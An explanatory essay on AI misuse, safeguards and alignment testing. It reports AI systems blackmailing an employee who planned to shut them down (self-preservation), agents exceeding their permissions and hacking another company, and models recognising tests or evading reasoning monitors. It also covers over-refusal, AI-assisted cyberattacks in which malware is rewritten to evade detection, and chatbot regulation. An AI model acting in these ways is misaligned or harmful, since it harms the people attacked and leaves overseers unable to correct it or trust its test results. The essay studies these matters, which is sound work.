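The evidence on cyberattacks changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had given attackers no new offensive capabilities. The models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and most of the help attackers did get, such as correcting code, was help that ordinary programmers also ask for.

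Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations it described, though people still chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected its malware, the group's AI system automatically rewrote the program until it went undetected. Defenders had relied on such detections to make attackers spend time and money on new tools.

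Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used AI agents to take more than 2,100 sets of access credentials from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates involved in an automated search for software flaws. In one month, the search produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

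Anthropic measures the extra harm an attacker can do with AI, which it calls uplift, by speed, scale and depth. It concludes that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. It says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

On 3 November 2026, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could now find old, neglected flaws on a huge scale, but did not say that AI had created new kinds of attack. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But it added that none of the weaknesses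 was new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

People disagree about whether AI gives attackers new abilities, largely because they have different attackers in mind. Professional attackers could already exploit an unpatched server, so AI mainly makes them faster. But Anthropic describes a lone activist who used Claude to attack many organisations at once, which that person could not have done without it.

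If the students' findings were real, the newly discovered flaws would add to what everyone can do. On 1 December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The view that AI only lowers costs is therefore harder to defend for cyberattacks than for fraud or disinformation. But the NCSC also says that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

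### Safeguards against misuse

Developers have four main tools against misuse:

- Refusal training: fine-tuning and preference training teach the model to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers: separate models read the user's request, the reply or both, and block what looks dangerous.
- Account monitoring: software and investigators look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, then ban the accounts responsible.
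- Limited or delayed release: the developer offers a model only to selected customers, or holds it back until the other safeguards are ready.

Determined users can sometimes get past these safeguards, which is why developers combine them.

Monitoring can find misuse that refusal training misses, because investigators see more than one request. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Some banned groups came back. Many attackers also use several companies' models, so no single company sees everything they do. Sharing information helps. For example, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

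Bans work less well when an attacker uses someone else's account. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's owner was one of the victims, so checking the owner's identity would not have revealed the attackers.

Delaying a release is a blunt way to prevent misuse. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while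 it strengthened its monitoring.

Besides the pause on releases, the same essay describes a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted it.

A pause keeps a model away from criminals, but also from everyone else. It gives less protection if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example, and wants the government to be able to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

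Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards deter misuse. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Claude Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026. It was a case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. All the other cases involved less capable models. But attackers may have preferred cheaper models or had less time to use the newest ones, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

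### Judging intent from a request

A language model can't distinguish a scammer's request to translate a love letter into Indonesian from the same request by someone with a partner in Jakarta. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into this "gray zone", which includes requests to translate text, modify code or create a website. Only the context shows whether such requests are part of a crime.

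When malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can flag more harmless requests than malicious ones. If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
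| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags about 10,000 harmless requests along with 99 malicious ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are malicious. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. False alarms far outnumber correct ones because so many more of the requests are harmless.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If the filter flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests but caught 80% of malicious ones, it would flag about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 10,000 and miss 20 malicious ones instead of one. The better threshold depends on the harm. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests to stop 99 spam emails would be absurd, but it might be reasonable to stop 99 requests for serious help with a biological weapon.

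Looking at a whole account can help much more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers, and the first filter checks several requests from each. An attacker's request is 99 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless user's, so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 99. The probability is about 1% after one flag, 49% after two and 99% after three. OpenAI says it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges.

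This calculation assumes, often wrongly, that one false alarm on an account does not make another more likely. A professional security tester may ask about break-ins every day, and the filter will keep flagging those requests for the same mistaken reason. Three flags on the tester's account are then hardly better evidence of misuse than one, and an automatic ban after three would remove a legitimate user.

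### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The average rate can be low even when one group of users is refused often. In the first example, if 2,000 of the million requests came from security testers and the filter flagged 40% of them, those 800 requests would be only 8% of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate could still be 1%, but a tester would be refused 40 times as often as the average user.

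Existing measurements do not cover security work, but they show that recent systems can be far too cautious. In Stranisci and colleagues' deliberately difficult sample, readers would have kept most of the sentences that modern guardrails flagged. ChatGPT for Teens was similarly overcautious, offering crisis resources for prompts that did not call for them.

Stricter filters can stop more misuse but also refuse more harmless requests, and companies' reports on misuse cover only the first effect. OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, counts the networks the company disrupted but not the harmless requests its models refused. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a stricter filter would do more good than harm.

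Attackers and defenders often need the same information about a program's flaws, attackers to exploit them and defenders to repair them. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of 2026, and the NCSC's chief executive said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin. A model that refuses to look for flaws would slow this work. Martin also reports that a senior NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which would make such a delay especially harmful.

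Over-refusal can also leave honest users worse off than criminals. A security tester at a bank may have to use the model their employer has approved, while a criminal can use a stolen account or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

One remedy is to verify who researchers are and give them a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The developer can then rely on evidence about the person instead of guessing from the request, which should reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But verification favours people at established companies over students and independent researchers, who also find flaws. Anyone who stole a verified researcher's account would get the same access, so the developer would still have to monitor verified accounts.

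### Models that anyone can download

Filters, monitoring and bans work only if the developer or another responsible company runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where nobody else sees what they ask. They can also undo its refusal training, and the developer can't take the model back. A company that sells access online can correct a bad decision later, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Before publishing weights, a developer should consider what the model could do without its safeguards, not only how it behaves with them.

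The NCSC says attacks cost less largely because attackers can combine publicly available hacking software, originally meant for authorised security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's reports probably understate their activity.

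Defenders of open models reply that closed ones are misused too. All the attacks in Anthropic's report used Claude, which is closed, and some attackers got access with stolen keys. This is a good argument against treating closed models as safe, but Anthropic detected and disrupted those operations, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on an attacker's own computer.

Another reply is that developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text suggest that this can work for a specialised subject. It is much less promising for fraud, because any model that can write a friendly letter in Indonesian can also write one for a scammer. In cybersecurity, leaving out knowledge of software flaws would also make a model less useful for fixing them.

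Open models also have benefits that a ban would remove. Researchers could trace sycophancy to particular stages of training only because the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had published versions from each stage. A clinic with a poor internet connection can run a small model offline, and a security tester can use an open model when a commercial chatbot keeps refusing their requests. These benefits are strong reasons to publish models that would add little to what criminals can already do, but weaker reasons to publish one that could help an amateur carry out a very severe attack.

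Another approach is to protect the targets, whatever model the attacker uses. Li and colleagues want more emphasis on measures outside the technology, such as public education and disclosure. The Cambodian dating scammers needed paid advertisements to find victims, and bank transfers or digital wallets to take their money. An advertising platform or a bank could have interrupted the scam even if the scammers had written every message with an open model.

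## How far changing the model can go

Most calls for safer and fairer models ask developers to change the model, although banks and advertising platforms can interrupt a scam without any change to the model behind it. These calls assume that changing the model will reduce the harm. That assumption is wrong if the model behaves better only in the situations its developer trained it on. Even if the assumption is right, developers need tests that can confirm it.

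### Whether training carries over to new situations

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how models from several companies behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave.

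In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They used three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it took the harmful option after different kinds of training.

| Extra training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
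| Similar honeypots, in which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model resists and explains why | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The first training set had about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. The model avoided the harmful option in all of them, but training on them made little difference. The team then had Claude write new answers under extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. In these answers, Claude discussed why the harmful option was wrong instead of just avoiding it.

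In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the model what to do. These ordinary chats are quite unlike a test in which the model acts by itself, but they worked as well as the largest set of honeypots with 1/28 as much text.

The two methods differed in automated audits, which look for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on honeypots, hardly ever used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like those in the test, because doing so can remove the warning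 sign and leave most of the problem in place.

The researchers think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as actions, and one of their experiments partly supports this. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So chats about dilemmas help little by themselves, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

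There is a good theoretical case for giving a model reasons, since an example of good behaviour is compatible with many rules. A model that learns to withhold a stranger's address may have learned to protect people's privacy, or only to refuse requests that contain the word "address". An explanation narrows the possibilities. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that what a model has read beforehand can have this effect too. They first trained each of two models on documents that discussed a different set of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

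In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail in tests fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. At 19%, the model was still unsafe, but the result suggests that a model learns some of its behaviour from descriptions of AI in its training data.

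Kutasov and colleagues worked only with Anthropic's models, and they tested a model acting alone in an invented office. They did not test whether chatbots flatter people or misjudge a dialect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took a broader approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents to devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several exchanges, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods.

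This is the best evidence so far that a fix can carry over, and it seems to conflict with the honeypot result. One difference is that the agents here had to improve several benchmarks for the same failure at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports three for privacy violations, and a method that exploits the quirks of one will probably do badly on the other two. The study also covered only failures that researchers already know how to measure, so OpenAI could not have used this approach in 2025 for a failure it was not yet testing for.

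Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He offers a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but he works at the company that reported the most encouraging results. His judgment is compatible with those results if training carries over only when developers choose the examples carefully and test behaviour in situations very different from them.

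### What the tests measure

Those checks depend on the quality of the tests. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues examined four common tests of stereotyping, including Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, the two on which InstructGPT showed no improvement. They found that it was often unclear what the tests measured, and that some of the paired sentences did not express a meaningful stereotype. A model's score on such a test, whether it improves or stays flat, may have little to do with how the model treats people.

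A sound test can still miss a problem because it checks the wrong thing. OpenAI checked its GPT-4o update for many things, but not for sycophancy. An audit that swaps Black and White names will not find prejudice against a dialect. Researchers who test a model through its API may see different behaviour from what the public sees in the chat window.

A perfect test score can prove little, as OpenAI's recent models show. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the finished product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which presents it as the company's most aligned model.

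OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's tests and safeguards. Six days after publishing it, the company added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is partly because a model that fails in none of 300 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. More attempts without a failure would lower that figure for similar tasks, but they would not show how the model behaves when a user asks for something quite different.

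#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, testers will measure the true rate of 10%. If it recognises half of them, they will measure 5%, and if it recognises nine in ten, 1%. The model would then appear ten times safer without any change in how it treats the public.

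OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) presented GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, summarises its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

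He may be right, but a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. A driver who notices a police car may already have been driving at the speed limit. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in well-disguised ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring audit was a step towards such a comparison.

Counting how often a model writes that it is in a test can miss cases where it doesn't write what it is internally representing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they applied this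 method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test but did not write so. The descriptions can be wrong, so they checked these findings with other methods.

Developers will probably need such tools more as models improve. Lindsey writes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss more. Outside auditors face this problem too, since companies rarely let them see a model's internal activity.

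### The model or the product

A test of the model and a test of the product can give opposite results. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one set of requests about how to evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. An early version rarely refused these requests when the product's separate filters were switched off, but every version refused them with all the safeguards on.

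After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Someone who tested only the finished product would not have found the weakness, because the filters had worked there. But the public uses the finished product, so it is unclear whether the model or the product needs to change.

#### The case against the chatbot

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that much of the harm comes from putting general-purpose models into chatbots. A search engine returns a list of sources that may disagree, whereas a chatbot usually returns one answer. The user does not see what the answer leaves out, and its fluent, helpful tone makes it feel like advice from someone competent. Even a list of references can make this worse if it persuades users that the answer has already been checked.

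Ghosh and colleagues compare chatbots with older tools that showed more of the work. A spreadsheet shows its formulas, so a coworker can find the faulty one. A chatbot often goes straight to a conclusion, and it tends to offer a choice of next steps rather than invite disagreement. Over time, they argue, people who rely on such answers lose the habit of weighing evidence and some of their skill at it.

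Switching to a competitor's chatbot is a poor way to get a second opinion, because different chatbots do not necessarily give different views. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who asked models from several companies for a metaphor about time and kept getting one of the same two metaphors.

The other half of their argument is about ease of use. Making a convincing fake nude took some technical skill until X's users could reply to a person's post and have Grok digitally undress that person. The ability to alter pictures comes from the model, but someone at the company decided to offer it in public replies to anyone's photograph.

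Ghosh and colleagues want more specialised tools instead of one chatbot for everything, and safeguards from the institutions that use them. They point to systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and does not need to converse.

Their description of single answers and misplaced trust is convincing, and it fits the case of the lawyers who filed invented cases. Their conclusion is less secure because they draw together other people's findings and do not compare the same model inside a chatbot and inside another product. A specialised tool can also be unfair without holding a conversation or being mistaken for a friend. Amazon's system for ranking CVs, for example, marked down women. A developer could also change the model itself by training a chatbot to present the main alternatives instead of a single answer.

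#### What companies gain

Companies design products partly to make money. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer a flattering chatbot, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. If so, better training methods alone will not solve the problem, because developers must also want to use them.

Companies have reasons to avoid harm too. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and a reputation for dangerous advice hurts sales to banks and hospitals. But these pressures do much less to protect people who are not customers, such as a classmate shown in a fake nude or a job applicant who never learns that a model marked her down.

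#### What a change to the model can reach

The main reply is that one change to a widely used model can improve every product built on it. Suppose 500 companies use a model that gives worse ratings to people who write in African-American English. If the developer corrects this, all 500 products can benefit. Otherwise each company has to discover the bias for itself, and most could only add an instruction not to discriminate, which Karvonen and Marks found unreliable in realistic hiring tests.

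The reply is strong for faults like this one, which appear wherever the model is used, but it has limits. A deployer may keep using the old version, and nobody can force an update on people who have downloaded the weights. A deployer can also undo good training with bad instructions, as xAI may have done with Grok. And the developer must choose one default for very different products, though a novelist may need a murder scene that would be inappropriate in a tutor for ten-year-olds.

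Faults in a shared model spread in the same way as improvements. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they could all reject someone it misjudges, whereas human recruiters would at least make different mistakes. This makes it more important both to correct the shared model and to keep some variety among the systems that make decisions about people.

Some harms hardly depend on the model. More training would not have made OpenAI's alerts reach the parents of a teenager in crisis, because the software around the model sends those alerts. Checking a user's age and asking the subject of a photograph for consent also depend on that software.

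### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

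The states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by assuring them that its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety, for example through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

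The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people into depending on its product.

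Other claims concern AI agents that broke into computer systems, including the one that attacked Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested these agents. Idaho's suit goes furthest, blaming the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". That will be much harder to prove in court than a misleading age rating.

The suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. Such laws generally let a state ask for an order against the unlawful practice, for financial penalties and for repayment to consumers. What OpenAI would have to change depends on the charge:

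- Deception is about disclosure. OpenAI could meet the charge by making ChatGPT safer, but also by making more modest claims about it.
- The charge about children's data calls for a different product, with better age checks and a proper way for parents to consent.
- The complaint about sycophancy comes closest to demanding a different model, though OpenAI could meet part of it by changing the chatbot's standing instructions.

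A settlement could go further than any one charge. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, in which it agreed to product changes that strengthen protections for children. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the states may get better parental controls and age checks without any promise about how the model behaves.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the company's fullest answer. OpenAI says that users must be at least 13, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teenage version has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use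 ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend on average under 15 minutes a day on it.

The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it gives little information about the few most at risk. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

OpenAI has a better defence on timing. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced the teenage version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests give them some support. OpenAI also wants rules that "apply to the entire AI industry". Such rules would suit OpenAI, but they are a reasonable response to competitors who gain by being less careful.

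### Laws on chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to write such rules. New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can maintain something like a personal relationship with a user. The European Union's AI Act covers AI much more broadly. The table lists the duties that apply most directly to chatbots.

| Law | A different model | A different product | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
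| New York, in force since November 2025 | No direct duty | A procedure to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | A notice, repeated every three hours in long conversations, that the user is not talking to a human |
| California, in force since January 2026 | No direct duty | A procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit images | A notice that the chatbot is AI if people could think otherwise; publication of the procedure; yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
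| EU AI Act, phased in since February 2025 | For the most capable general-purpose models, a duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks | A ban on manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm | A notice that people are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious; technical documentation; a public summary of the training content |

The two American laws mainly regulate the service around the model. A company can comply by adding a filter, a timer and a notice, whichever model it uses. That makes the duties fairly easy to check, and they apply even to a company that builds a companion on someone else's model. California also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend only on the state.

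The notices are probably the weakest part. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies influenced people just as much when they knew the replies came from an AI. Allan Brooks knew throughout that he was using ChatGPT. A notice can help someone who thinks they are talking to a person, but many of the people in the known cases of delusion instead believed that the software was conscious or had discovered something extraordinary.

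Break reminders are more promising because they interrupt the conversation, but California requires them only every three hours. A teenager could talk to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening without the law requiring a reminder.

Yearly reports on referrals would give researchers a number they now lack, but they would need to interpret it carefully. A company could report more referrals because more of its users are in crisis, because it detects crises better, or because it refers people who do not need help.

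The EU comes closest to requiring a better model. It places duties on the developer of a general-purpose model as well as on the companies that build products with it. The developer must tell those companies what the model can and cannot do, so a bank can learn of a known weakness before it builds a help desk on the model. Developers of the most capable models must also try to make them misbehave in tests, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

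These duties concern large-scale risks, so they may not cover a modest prejudice against one dialect. The Act addresses some unfairness through its rules on "high-risk" uses, which include software that screens job applicants. Suppliers of these systems must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Human oversight may achieve little, since people often follow biased recommendations.

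A regulator can require a developer to test a model and publish the results, but cannot ensure that the model behaves the same way in public as it does when it can detect that it is being tested. Reports of serious incidents are a useful check because they come from real use, but they depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with the model.
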